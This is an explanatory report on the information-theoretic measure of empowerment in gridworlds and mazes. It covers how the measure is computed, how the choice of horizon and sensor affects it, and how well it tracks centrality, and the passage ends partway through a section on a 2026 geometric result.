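# Empowerment in mazes and gridworlds: seeking central positions, avoiding traps and looking ahead

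## What empowerment measures in a gridworld

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a program, can affect what it will later observe. It is expressed in bits and rises with the number of distinguishable futures the agent could bring about from where it stands. Much of the research uses a simulated agent in a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time, sometimes between walls that form a maze. Gridworlds are crude, but on a small board a computer can follow every possible sequence of moves and count the results, so the values are usually exact.

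Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They objected that designers build most utility functions, the rules that score situations as better or worse for an agent, for one system and one task, and have to rebuild them when either changes. They wanted a function that would apply to any body with sensors and actuators, and that an agent could compute without global knowledge of the world. They based it on what animals and people strive for when no particular goal is pressing. High rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. As a rule of thumb, having more of either helps someone who does not yet know what to do. They summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

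Empowerment has a precedent in the board game Othello (also known as Reversi). Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv write in *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, that Othello strategy made a breakthrough when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player in a given position. A player with more moves is on average better off, whatever their plan.

Counting an agent's available moves doesn't measure its control, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results on different occasions. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has no control, so it has less than an agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart. A useful measure has to count outcomes and give less weight to those the agent can't produce reliably. Channel capacity, an existing quantity from information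 theory, does both.

### The channel from actions to observations

Information theory deals with a sender, a receiver and a channel between them. The sender puts in a signal X and the receiver gets a signal Y. The channel is the list of probabilities p(y|x) that input x comes out as y. Entropy is the receiver's uncertainty about Y before anything arrives:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the input reduces that uncertainty:

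I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes the sender's habits from the calculation by taking the best case over all of them:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, which matters when measuring control. A barometer and a storm can share a lot of it, although the barometer doesn't affect the weather. Capacity, by contrast, assumes complete control over the input, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, so it measures influence only from cause to effect.

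Empowerment is the capacity of a channel whose sender and receiver are the same agent at different times. The input is a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ = (Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁). The output is the agent's sensor reading after the last of them, Sₜ₊ₙ. For an agent that starts in state s, the n-step empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

and the number of steps n is the horizon.

Empowerment is a maximum over the probabilities with which an agent could choose its actions, so it doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves. For example, consider an agent in the corner of a walled board with five actions, four moves and staying put. Two of the moves run into walls, so three of the five actions leave it in the corner. If it chose among the five with equal probability, its action and its next position would share 1.37 bits of information. If it instead stayed put with probability one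 third and took each open move with probability one third, they would share log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the most possible. The one-step empowerment of the corner is therefore 1.58 bits.

The definition also assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent chooses each action after seeing the current state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a closed-loop version of empowerment. It is never lower than the open-loop version, because the policies it maximises over include fixed sequences. In a gridworld without noise, the agent can end in the same cells under either version, because an agent that knows the rules can predict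 the result of every move and learns nothing by observing along the way.

### Without noise, empowerment counts cells

Most of the early gridworlds have no noise, and there the formula collapses into something much simpler. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so nothing about the final state remains uncertain once the sequence is known. H(S|A) is zero, and the mutual information is just H(S), the entropy of the final state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field up to that point, complete the step: entropy is highest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this, by picking one sequence for each outcome and using those sequences equally often. Hence

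Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinct states the agent can be in after n steps)

Those states make up the reachable set. The corner above had a reachable set of three cells, which is where log₂ 3 came from.

Klyubin and colleagues began with an infinite grid with no walls, the same five actions, and a sensor that reports the agent's position. After n steps, the agent can be in any cell at most n moves away. There is one cell at distance 0, four at distance 1, eight at distance 2, and in general 4k at distance k ≥ 1, so the total is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1.

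| Horizon n | Action sequences (5ⁿ) | Reachable cells | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | log₂ 221 ≈ 7.79 |

This formula depends on the stay action, which lets the agent reach a nearby cell early and wait there. Without it, every move on an open grid takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, as on a chessboard, so after five moves it can only be in one of the 36 cells within reach whose colour is opposite to that of its starting cell.

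Empowerment is the same everywhere on the open grid because all the cells are alike. It differs between cells only when something breaks this uniformity, such as the walls of the mazes that Klyubin and colleagues mapped in the same paper. The logarithm makes these differences look small. An agent that loses half its reachable cells loses exactly one bit of empowerment, while one that loses three of 61 cells loses about 0.07 bits. Taking the logarithm never changes which of two cells scores higher, so counting reachable cells is enough to rank the cells of a noiseless grid.

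### What the agent senses and what it must know

Strictly, the count is of distinct sensor readings, so two outcomes that give the same reading count as one. We have counted cells so far because the sensor reported cells. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined empowerment in terms of what the agent can sense. In an example from the companion paper, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know of that control, and under their definition it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

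The choice of sensor can therefore change the numbers greatly, even on the same board. If the agent on the open grid could sense only its column, it could be in any of 11 columns after five steps, and its empowerment would be log₂ 11, about 3.46 bits, instead of 5.93. If it could sense its position and every action it had taken, all 3,125 five-step sequences would give different readings, and its empowerment would be 11.61 bits. The value would be the same in the corner of a maze, because bumping into a wall and standing still would now count as different outcomes. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that can tell all its action sequences apart has the same empowerment everywhere, and so has no reason to prefer any place to another. The 2005 maps of a board with a pushable box also show the sensor's effect, since the result depends on whether the agent can sense the box.

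Studies also differ in whether they count end states or whole routes. Gridworld studies that follow the 2005 papers generally count end states. The closed-loop version by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead takes the full trajectory as its output. In a world without noise, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so two routes to the same cell count separately. Both conventions are valid, but their values are not comparable.

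Calculating empowerment requires a model of the world's dynamics, which gives the probability p(sₜ₊ₙ|aⁿ) of each sensor reading after each sequence of n actions. In a gridworld, the programmer wrote the rules and can supply these probabilities. Elsewhere, someone has to find them out. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) mentions probing the channel with independent random actions, building a full probabilistic model or, under certain conditions, working from observation alone. The model can be local, covering only what might happen within n steps. If the model is wrong, the result is the agent's estimate of its empowerment rather than the true value. Salge and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly.

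They also note that empowerment gives an agent no incentive to improve its model. A curious agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment will stay in a part of the world it hardly knows if its empowerment there is high. When a gridworld agent appears to show foresight, much of that foresight may have come from the rules it was given.

### Dead ends and traps

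An agent in a maze can have low empowerment because it is in a dead end or because it is in a trap. A dead end, such as the closed end of a corridor, offers few onward moves, but the agent can walk back out and loses only a few steps. A trap permanently removes options, as when the agent falls into a pit, a predator captures it, or a box gets stuck in a corner and can't be pulled out.

Death is the most extreme trap. Klyubin and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a simple way to include a predator in the calculation is to assume that all the agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead. A dead agent can then reach only one state at any horizon, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero. Salge and colleagues go further and treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that prefers higher empowerment is also averse to dying. This works only if someone has written death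 into the world model as a state with no exits.

Most traps are less extreme, and a single value of Eₙ does not always separate them from dead ends. For example, the closed end of a long corridor one cell wide and a sealed chamber of two cells both score 1 bit at a horizon of one step, because the agent can only stay or move to the neighbouring cell. At a horizon of five steps, an agent starting at the corridor's end can move out along the corridor and reach any of six cells, which gives 2.58 bits. The chamber still has only two reachable cells and scores 1 bit.

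Even a long horizon can fail to reveal a trap. Suppose a one-way door leads into a very large empty hall. Near the middle of the hall, the agent can reach 61 cells within five steps, the same number as on the open grid, even though it can never return to the cells outside. The formula depends only on how many states the agent can reach, not on which states they are or whether it could reach others earlier.

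Empowerment can also change little as an agent approaches a trap, because falling into a pit counts as one of the distinguishable outcomes. An agent beside a pit on an otherwise open grid has five possible outcomes after one step (four cells and the pit), the same number as anywhere else. At a horizon of two it has 12 outcomes instead of 13, because it can no longer cross the pit's cell to the one beyond. Empowerment falls to zero only once the agent is in the pit. Whether the agent avoids the pit must therefore depend on whether its method of choosing moves compares the state after the fall with the alternatives.

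### What a high value leaves open

The definition of empowerment doesn't specify how an agent chooses its actions. It includes a distribution over action sequences, which can be mistaken for a description of the agent's behaviour. The wording of the founding paper could encourage this mistake, because Klyubin and colleagues describe the maximising distribution as the one an agent should follow to send the most information into its own sensors. But sending information is a different aim from keeping options open. In the corner example, the maximising distribution has the agent stand still a third of the time and doesn't favour moving towards better-connected cells. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are firmer, treating the maximising distribution as a way to score a state and not as a model of what an agent will do there. The appendix to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state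 path space* (2022) notes the same separation in an experiment with a four-room gridworld, where the agent scores each neighbouring state by its empowerment and moves to the highest-scoring one. The action sequences used to compute the scores are not the ones the agent carries out.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is what an agent could do from a state, the quantity that the 2005 papers defined. Effective empowerment is the influence that a particular way of behaving actually exerts. In the paper's example, a trained hiker who climbs to a mountain's peak and stays there has many trails to choose from but uses none of them. Setting off down a trail exercises that choice, but the hiker gives some of it up with each step.

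An agent that seeks potential empowerment tries to reach states where empowerment is high, but it still needs a rule for choosing its moves. It might look one move ahead and go to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment, or add up the empowerment values along each path and take the path with the highest total. Different rules can lead it to different places on the same map.

The horizon, n, makes an agent's behaviour similarly hard to interpret. Klyubin and colleagues describe n as the foresight of the measure, because only features within reach of n actions can affect the value. But the experimenter usually picks n, and the measure counts every state reachable at step n equally and ignores whatever might happen at step n + 1. If an agent leaves a corridor or refuses to step into a pit, it may have weighed what it could still do later, or the experimenter may have chosen a horizon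 just long enough to include the danger and a decision rule that then produced the behaviour. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes experiments that vary the horizon and the rule separately.

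## Computing an empowerment map and choosing the horizon

An empowerment map gives the empowerment of every cell in a maze, or of every state in a more complicated world. A programmer can compute the map without running an agent, because the calculation needs only the rules of the world, what the agent can do and sense, and a horizon.

### From the rules to a map

The programmer first defines the state, which must contain everything that affects what happens next. In a bare maze that is the agent's cell, but in a world with a pushable box it also includes the box's position. The programmer then lists the actions and writes a rule for what each one does in each state, including what happens when the agent walks into a wall. The choice of sensor determines which end states the agent can tell apart.

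For each state, a program then runs every sequence of n actions through the rules and records the final sensor reading. Without noise, the state's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings.

Most of this work is repetition. On an open board, moving left then up leads to the same cell as moving up then left, so the agent's options from there are the same. Breadth-first search avoids the repetition by keeping one copy of each state. It applies every action to the starting state, collects the distinct results, applies every action to each of those, and continues for n rounds. The states from the last round are the reachable set.

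If the agent can also stand still, the reachable set is every state at most n moves away. Anthony's (2017) doctoral thesis on empowerment, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, uses this shortcut and counts states by distance. To find the 221 cells within ten moves on an open grid, a search has to try five actions in each of the 181 cells within nine moves, applying the rules 905 times. Running every action sequence separately would require 9.8 million runs of ten steps each.

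The search has to compare whole states, even if the agent senses only part of them. Suppose two routes end in the same cell, but the agent picks up a key on one of them. If the program merged the routes because the agent senses only its position, it might discard the one with the key and miss the rooms that the key opens. The program should use the sensor only at the end, when it counts the readings.

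### The maze maps of 2005

Klyubin and colleagues applied the noiseless calculation to a 10 × 10 maze with walls between some cells. The agent had the usual five actions and sensed its position. They calculated each cell's empowerment at four horizons. The cell counts below are derived from their empowerment ranges in bits.

| Horizon n | Empowerment in the maze, in bits | Cells reachable from the worst and the best cell | Cells reachable on an open grid |
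|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2.32 | 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 and 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 and 46 | 61 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 and 85 | 221 |

Klyubin and colleagues evaluated the formula in each cell and shaded the cell according to the result, without moving an agent through this maze. They scaled the shading of each map separately, so the same shade stands for different values in different maps.

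The one-step map is crude because each cell can reach only two to five cells, which allows just four values, and each value depends entirely on the walls around that cell. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a room with walls just beyond its next step would have the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. At two steps, the best cell still reaches all 13 cells that it would reach on an open grid. By five steps, the walls prevent even the best cell from reaching a quarter of the cells it would reach on an open grid, and the map begins to reflect the layout of the maze around each cell. The maps for longer horizons also roughly track each cell's average distance to the rest of the maze.

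The gap in empowerment between the best and worst cells rises from 1.32 bits at one step to 2.12 at two, but is down to 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten. In ten steps, an agent starting from the best cell can reach 85 of the 100 cells, so a longer horizon can add few more, while most of the maze is still out of reach from the worst cell.

These figures are specific to this maze. For a different maze, Anthony reports five-step empowerment ranging from 2.58 to 4.64 bits, which corresponds to 6 and 25 cells. A value of 4 bits would be near the bottom of the 2005 map but near the top of Anthony's.

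### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting fails when the world is noisy, because one sequence can lead to several readings with different probabilities. The program then has to find the distribution over sequences that maximizes the mutual information between the sequence and the final reading. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972.

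The algorithm starts by giving every action sequence aᵥ the same probability pᵥ. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how likely each reading s is overall, given the current probabilities: q(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ p(s|aᵢ).
2. For each sequence, calculate how far its outcomes differ from that overall pattern: dᵥ = Σₛ p(s|aᵥ) ln [p(s|aᵥ) / q(s)].
3. Multiply each pᵥ by exp(dᵥ), then divide all of them by their total so that they again sum to one.

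Each round shifts probability from sequences that duplicate others to sequences with distinctive outcomes. The sum Σ pᵥdᵥ is the current estimate of empowerment, which the program divides by ln 2 to convert to bits. Salge and colleagues describe stopping either after a fixed number of rounds or once the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold. They also warn against starting any sequence at zero probability, because multiplication cannot raise it.

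In the corner of a walled board, for example, three of the agent's five actions leave it in place. If all five actions are equally likely, the agent stays in the corner with probability 3/5 and reaches each of the two neighbouring cells with probability 1/5. The update multiplies the probability of each wasted action by 5/3 and that of each useful move by 5. After division by the total, each useful move has probability 1/3 and the three wasted actions share the remaining 1/3. This raises the estimate from 1.37 to 1.58 bits, the exact value. In any noiseless world, one update is enough because it makes all reachable outcomes equally likely.

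The algorithm needs more rounds when the outcomes of actions are noisy. For example, suppose an agent can stay put, which always works, or step forward, which works half the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. Choosing the two actions with equal probability gives 0.311 bits. One update lowers the probability of stepping from 0.5 to 0.464 and gives 0.317 bits. Further rounds move the probability toward 0.4 and the result toward 0.322 bits, where d is the same for both actions and updates no longer change the probabilities. The result would be 1 bit if the agent could reliably reach each of its two possible destinations.

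The same update works when states vary continuously, as a real robot's position does. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), Jung, Polani and Stone replace the sum over readings with an integral. Salge and colleagues add that this integral is hard to evaluate and even its approximations take a lot of computation.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) contrasts this calculation with value iteration, a common planning method that computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. With each round of value iteration, information about distant rewards spreads back another step. Blahut–Arimoto solves each state separately, without using results from neighbouring states, so however many rounds it runs, the result contains no information about anything more than n steps away.

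### The cost of a longer horizon

Each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* concludes that this growth puts a practical upper limit on n. For a gridworld with four rooms and up to nine actions per cell, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* used a horizon of five steps, which gives up to 59,049 sequences. This horizon was long enough for the agent to take other rooms into account and short enough to compute.

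When the world has no noise, the way to handle the large number of action sequences with the least computation is to keep one sequence for each state reached. In a world with a pushable box, Anthony found that the 30-step sequences from one starting position, about 9 × 10²⁰ in all, reached only 419,121 states. In a noisy world, a program can safely merge two sequences only if each sensor reading is as likely after one as after the other, which happens less often.

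Discarding some of the reached states as well reduces the computation further. Salge and colleagues describe impoverished empowerment, which examines all n-step sequences, keeps a small number that contribute most to empowerment, and then extends each of those by another n steps. With five actions, keeping ten five-step sequences and extending them once takes 34,375 five-step runs, compared with 9.8 million ten-step runs for the full calculation. However, the program may drop a sequence that would have become valuable later. A little noise helps by making the method favour sequences that spread out. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells count for as much as two that end far apart, but noise makes the outcomes of the neighbouring ones overlap.

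A program can also try only a random sample of the sequences. The agent can reach every state the program finds, so in a noiseless world a sample can only underestimate empowerment. The error is worst where a few precise moves lead to a large new area, because a random sequence rarely contains those moves.

Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, tried to direct the sampling better. Their test world resembled the game Minecraft, a three-dimensional grid in which an agent with 12 actions can walk, pick up blocks and put them down, and dies if it is next to lava. Tree search treats the possible sequences as a branching tree and puts more effort into promising branches. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", is a rule for choosing the branch. In their version, a branch scores

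(different readings found so far ÷ visits) + 0.01 × √(log of visits to the root ÷ visits)

The first term favours branches that keep producing new readings, and the second favours branches the search has neglected. The researchers also tested three additions: a bonus for readings that no sibling branch has found, a count of the readings along the way as well as at the end, and a full search of the last step. They acknowledge that counting readings along the way measures a somewhat different quantity from empowerment, but it makes even a single sequence informative. For example, if the first action kills the agent, every later reading in the sequence is the same.

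They compared the methods in 1,000 random worlds at a horizon of four, where an exhaustive search could find the right answer. With the smallest budgets, the methods found the best first action in about a quarter of the worlds, roughly as often as chance. With more computing, but still less than the exhaustive search needed, tree search with the additions did better than random sampling.

In a test with a longer horizon, the agent started on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing the bridge took one particular sequence of four moves. A ten-step horizon was long enough to include the far side, but with 12 actions there are about 62 billion ten-step sequences, and the search could apply the world's rules at most 10,000 times. In 100 trials, the agent with random sampling started towards the bridge 2% of the time. Plain tree search also stayed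 below 5%, while the version with all three additions reached 52%. All the agents had the same horizon, though an observer could easily have attributed the difference to how far ahead they looked.

### Estimating empowerment from data

Enumeration and tree search need the rules of the world and a finite list of actions. Where these are missing, researchers train neural networks to estimate empowerment instead of listing every action sequence. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) used one network to propose sequences of n actions and a second to infer the agent's actions from the starting and end states. The better the second network does this, the more information the end state carries about the actions.

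Methods of this kind usually learn while the agent acts in the world. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, present what they describe as the first estimator of maximal empowerment that learns only from existing recordings, which can come from an agent following any unknown policy. It uses 50 numbered skills, or ways of behaving. For each skill, a network predicts which states the agent would later occupy. The network learns from single recorded steps by making its prediction for one state consistent with its prediction for the next. At the same time, the system adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. A state's estimated empowerment is the mutual information between the skill number and the future state.

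One test world was a maze for a simulated walking robot called an ant. The empowerment map peaked at the maze's two corridor junctions and fell off in dead ends and corners. In another maze, with one-way teleporters, estimated empowerment dropped sharply at the teleporter entrances, where the agent cannot control which exit it comes out of.

These maps look right, but Garg and colleagues could not check them against exact values because, they explain, true empowerment is intractable to calculate in such worlds. They instead judged the estimator by whether it gave high values where they expected them, such as towards the centre of a maze rather than in its dead ends. The ant map is therefore good evidence that the estimator behaves sensibly, but weaker evidence that junctions have the highest empowerment, since that expectation was part of the test.

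The comparison with other estimators suggests that a sensible map is hard to get. Garg and colleagues adapted four existing methods to recorded data, and none gave a comparable result. One captured only the coarser trends, with a lot of noise, and another produced virtually unbounded values. A third gave nearly every position the highest value that its number of skills allowed. Their own method risked the same problem, because in a continuous world without noise, two skills almost never pass through exactly the same point, so 50 skills would be perfectly distinguishable even if their paths ran side by side. Garg and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the actions, so that skills with similar paths overlap and only those that lead to different places count as different.

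### A room with a corridor

A small example, calculated for this report, shows how much the horizon can change a map. A 3 × 3 room has a dead-end corridor, four cells long and one cell wide, leading from the middle of one side. The agent has the usual five actions and senses its position, and there is no noise. The doorway is the room cell next to the corridor. The table gives the number of cells the agent can reach from four starting points.

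| Horizon n | Room's centre | Doorway | Far corner of the room | Corridor's end | Highest-scoring cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | centre and doorway |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | centre |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 4 | doorway |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 5 | doorway and first corridor cell |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 8 | six cells |
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 11 | ten cells |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | all 13 cells |

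At one step, the centre and the doorway tie because each has four open neighbours, and the calculation doesn't take into account where those neighbours lead. At two steps, the centre leads with 10 cells (3.32 bits), which are the whole room and the first corridor cell. The doorway has 9 and the corridor's end has 3. At three steps, the doorway overtakes the centre by 12 cells to 11, because the agent can reach the whole room and three corridor cells from there. From seven steps on, every cell scores log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

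The room and the agent are the same in the second and third rows, but the position with the highest empowerment moves from the middle of the room at n = 2 to the exit at n = 3. Someone who reported either position would be correct for the horizon they chose.

An empowerment map can fail to distinguish two places if the horizon is too short or too long. Anthony calls the first effect blindness and the second boredom. Blindness occurs when the feature that distinguishes the places is more than n moves from both. Boredom occurs when the agent can get anywhere within n moves from either place. In a noiseless world where the agent can stand still and can walk between any two cells, the map becomes completely flat once n reaches the distance between the two cells furthest apart. In the example, that distance is seven moves, from the far corner to the corridor's end. In a connected maze of 100 cells,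 it can't be more than 99, so a 100-step map of the 2005 maze would give every cell log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Too detailed a sensor can also produce a flat map, which Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because an all-powerful agent sees no structure in its world.

A long horizon evens out empowerment only among positions that the agent can walk between. The end of the corridor eventually has as much empowerment as the room because the agent has time to leave it. A small sealed chamber would always have less, so a horizon too long to show dead ends can still show a trap that leaves the agent with less space.

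### Choosing a horizon, or a discount instead

A short horizon requires less computation and is more reliable, because the model of the world has to be right only for the next few steps. A long horizon can include distant features, such as a bridge or a door, that matter more than anything nearby. Anthony suggests starting with the lowest n and raising it only if the agent finds nothing to influence. This saves computation, but the search can stop too early. In the room with the corridor, the one-step map already distinguishes the doorway from the corridor's end, so a search for the first n that shows any difference would stop before reaching a horizon long enough to distinguish the centre from the doorway.

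Anthony doubts that a single best value of n exists. The best horizon may depend on the part of the world, the task and the time available to think. Having to choose n is also awkward in principle, because empowerment is supposed to depend only on the agent's body and its world, and n comes from outside both. Sometimes the agent's situation determines n. If an agent is waiting for an instruction to go to some cell and will then have exactly three moves to get there, three-step empowerment counts the instructions it could carry out, and the doorway is the best place to wait. With two moves, it should wait in the centre.

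Most agents have no such deadline. Anthony's own remedy, the soft horizon, also takes into account what the agent could still do after the n steps. Another remedy is to replace the cut-off with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later times less weight. In the definition used by Ji and colleagues, the agent commits to a skill that can react to what happens along the way, and the outcome is the agent's state at a random time instead of after exactly n steps. The probability that this time comes after exactly t steps is (1 − γ)γᵗ, and the average wait is γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is 1 step for γ = 0.5, 19 for γ = 0.95 and 99 for γ = 0.99, the value Garg and colleagues used.

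A discount suits an agent that doesn't know when it will need its options. Discounting doesn't exclude features that lie just beyond a fixed horizon. Distance still matters when every cell is within reach, because a longer trip is more likely to be unfinished when the agent needs its options. In the room with the corridor and γ = 0.99, an agent heading from the corridor's end to the far corner has a 6.8% chance of not arriving in time. From the doorway, every cell is within four moves, so the chance is at most 3.9%. A seven-step count gives both starting points the same empowerment. However, discounted empowerment isn't a simple count of cells, even without noise, so the program has to search for the best set of skills.

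The user still has to choose γ, and this choice can move the peak of the map, just as the choice of n can. Ji and colleagues calculated maps for gridworlds with a door. At γ = 0.5, the highest values were at a central door in one layout, but in the middle of each half of the room in another. At γ = 0.95, the high values shifted with the door's position.

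## Checking whether high-empowerment cells are central

An n-step count covers only what lies within n moves of the agent. Yet researchers have found since 2005 that cells with high counts tend to have short average distances to all other cells in the world. Where this holds, an agent could find a good position in a huge maze by examining only its surroundings. Nothing beyond n moves affects the count, so any match depends on how the particular world is laid out and can't hold in every world.

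Klyubin and colleagues made the first comparison, using their 10 × 10 maze. For each cell, they plotted the average shortest-path length to all the other cells, which ranged from roughly 6 to 16 moves, against ten-step empowerment. Cells with short average distances generally had high empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues described the two measures as "roughly anti-correlated" but gave no coefficient. The test was lenient because ten steps from the best cell can reach 85 of the maze's 100 cells, so ten-step empowerment is hardly a local measure in this maze.

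They also said the two measures would differ for an agent avoiding a predator. A map of average distances would be little help to the agent, whereas empowerment would change once the world model included being eaten.

The two measures are related because both come from the same counts. Let N be the number of cells in a noiseless maze, and let Rₖ be the number within k moves of a given cell, including the cell itself. A cell that is d moves away is missing from exactly d of these counts, R₀ to R_d₋₁. Hence

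sum of distances = (N − R₀) + (N − R₁) + (N − R₂) + …

The sum of distances depends on the counts at every horizon, while n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the count at horizon n. The two measures rank cells the same way when cells with higher counts at horizon n also have higher counts at most other horizons.

Empowerment and centrality don't always agree, even in the small room with a corridor. The doorway is the most central cell, since its distances to the other 12 cells add up to 25 moves, compared with 26 for the room's centre. Of the counts in the earlier table, only the three-step count is highest at the doorway alone. At four steps the doorway ties with the first corridor cell, whose distances add up to 30, because every cell is within four moves of both. A cell can therefore have the highest four-step count because no cell is very far from it, even if it isn't close to most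 of them.

### The 2008 comparison on two large graphs

In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the relation on two much larger worlds. They represented each world as a graph, in which every node is a complete state and every link is an action that leads from one state to another. Their global measure was closeness centrality, which in the version they computed is

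C(v) = (g − 1) / Σ d(v, u)

where g is the number of nodes, d(v, u) is the length of the shortest path from v to u, and the sum runs over all other nodes. It is simply one divided by the average distance. Calculating it requires the whole graph, whereas n-step empowerment requires only the part within n links.

One of the worlds was the open grid with a pushable box, where the agent senses its own position and the box's. An infinite grid has no average distance, so they made a finite graph by starting the agent on top of the box and following every sequence of 30 actions, which gave the 419,121 states mentioned earlier. They calculated closeness for all of these states, then 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment for those in which the box was still in its original place, with the agent at each cell it could reach in 30 moves.

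When the agent was near enough to the box to push it within n moves, empowerment and closeness rose together. Anthony and colleagues describe the correlation as very strong, though the evidence, as in 2005, is a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. Farther away, closeness continued to vary but empowerment stayed at its open-grid value. They call this the horizon effect, and it covers most of the map. An agent on an open grid can reach 1,861 cells in 30 moves, and only 113 of them are within seven moves of the box. In the other 94%, empowerment did not indicate which way the box lay, even with the longest horizon they tried.

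Closeness rises near the box partly because the box has moved in more than 99% of the 419,121 states, and the agent can reach those states only by walking to the box first. The way Anthony and colleagues built the graph also contributes. They started the search at the box, which puts it in the middle of the finite graph, and states near the middle would have short average distances even if the agent couldn't push anything. To check whether the cut-off distorted the results, they compared graphs made from 20, 25 and 30 actions and found that closeness in one was almost a linear function of closeness in another. This is good evidence that the size of the graph didn't matter much. But all three graphs had the same middle, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of the starting point.

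Their other world was a random scale-free graph with no spatial layout, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. They began with three linked nodes and added others one at a time until there were 400,000, joining each new node to three existing ones and favouring those that already had many links. They then compared closeness with empowerment at horizons of two to seven steps.

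Among the more central nodes, two-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness, and three-step empowerment correlated even more strongly. The correlation among those nodes weakened at longer horizons. Paths in such a graph are short, so after a few more steps an agent could reach almost any node from almost any other. Nearly all nodes therefore had about the same empowerment, close to the maximum of log₂ 400,000, or 18.6 bits. Anthony and colleagues concede that the agreement at short horizons may not be surprising in a graph of this kind. A heavily linked node has many others within two steps, and the same links shorten its paths to all other nodes.

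Anthony and colleagues conclude that the correlation is strong if n is suitable. That condition is hard to use in an unexplored world. An agent can't check its choice of n by comparing its counts with closeness, because calculating closeness requires the map that the count was meant to replace. They used centrality only as a "sanity check" on empowerment, and expected that a version of closeness restricted to nearby nodes would have correlated about as well.

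In a 2013 review of this work, Salge and colleagues suspected that whether empowerment tracks a global property depends on how regular the world is. A cell's neighbourhood is a fair sample of the rest of the world if every part is built in much the same way, but not if there are pockets with different local rules. They knew of no characterization, even a partial one, of the worlds in which empowerment does track a global property.

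Regularity alone isn't enough, though. In a straight corridor of 100 cells, every cell at least five moves from both ends has the same five-step empowerment, log₂ 11 or 3.46 bits, even though the middle cell is on average 25 moves from the others and the sixth cell from the end is on average 45. At a short horizon, an open courtyard on the edge of a maze of narrow passages scores higher than the middle of the maze, because more cells can be reached from it.

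### Empowerment as the radius of a region

In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment exactly equals a kind of centrality defined by how easily an observer could tell an agent's possible futures apart. Their result, which also covers worlds with noise, goes beyond correlating empowerment with an existing measure of centrality.

It starts from what they call a discounted state occupancy. Suppose an agent begins in state s and follows a skill z. Its occupancy is the probability of finding it in each state at the random time used in discounted empowerment:

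p(s₊ | s, z) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s₊ after t steps)

If the agent steps from cell A to cell B and stays there, with γ = 0.95 its occupancy is 5% in A and 95% in B. Every way of behaving gives a list of probabilities, one for each state, that add up to one.

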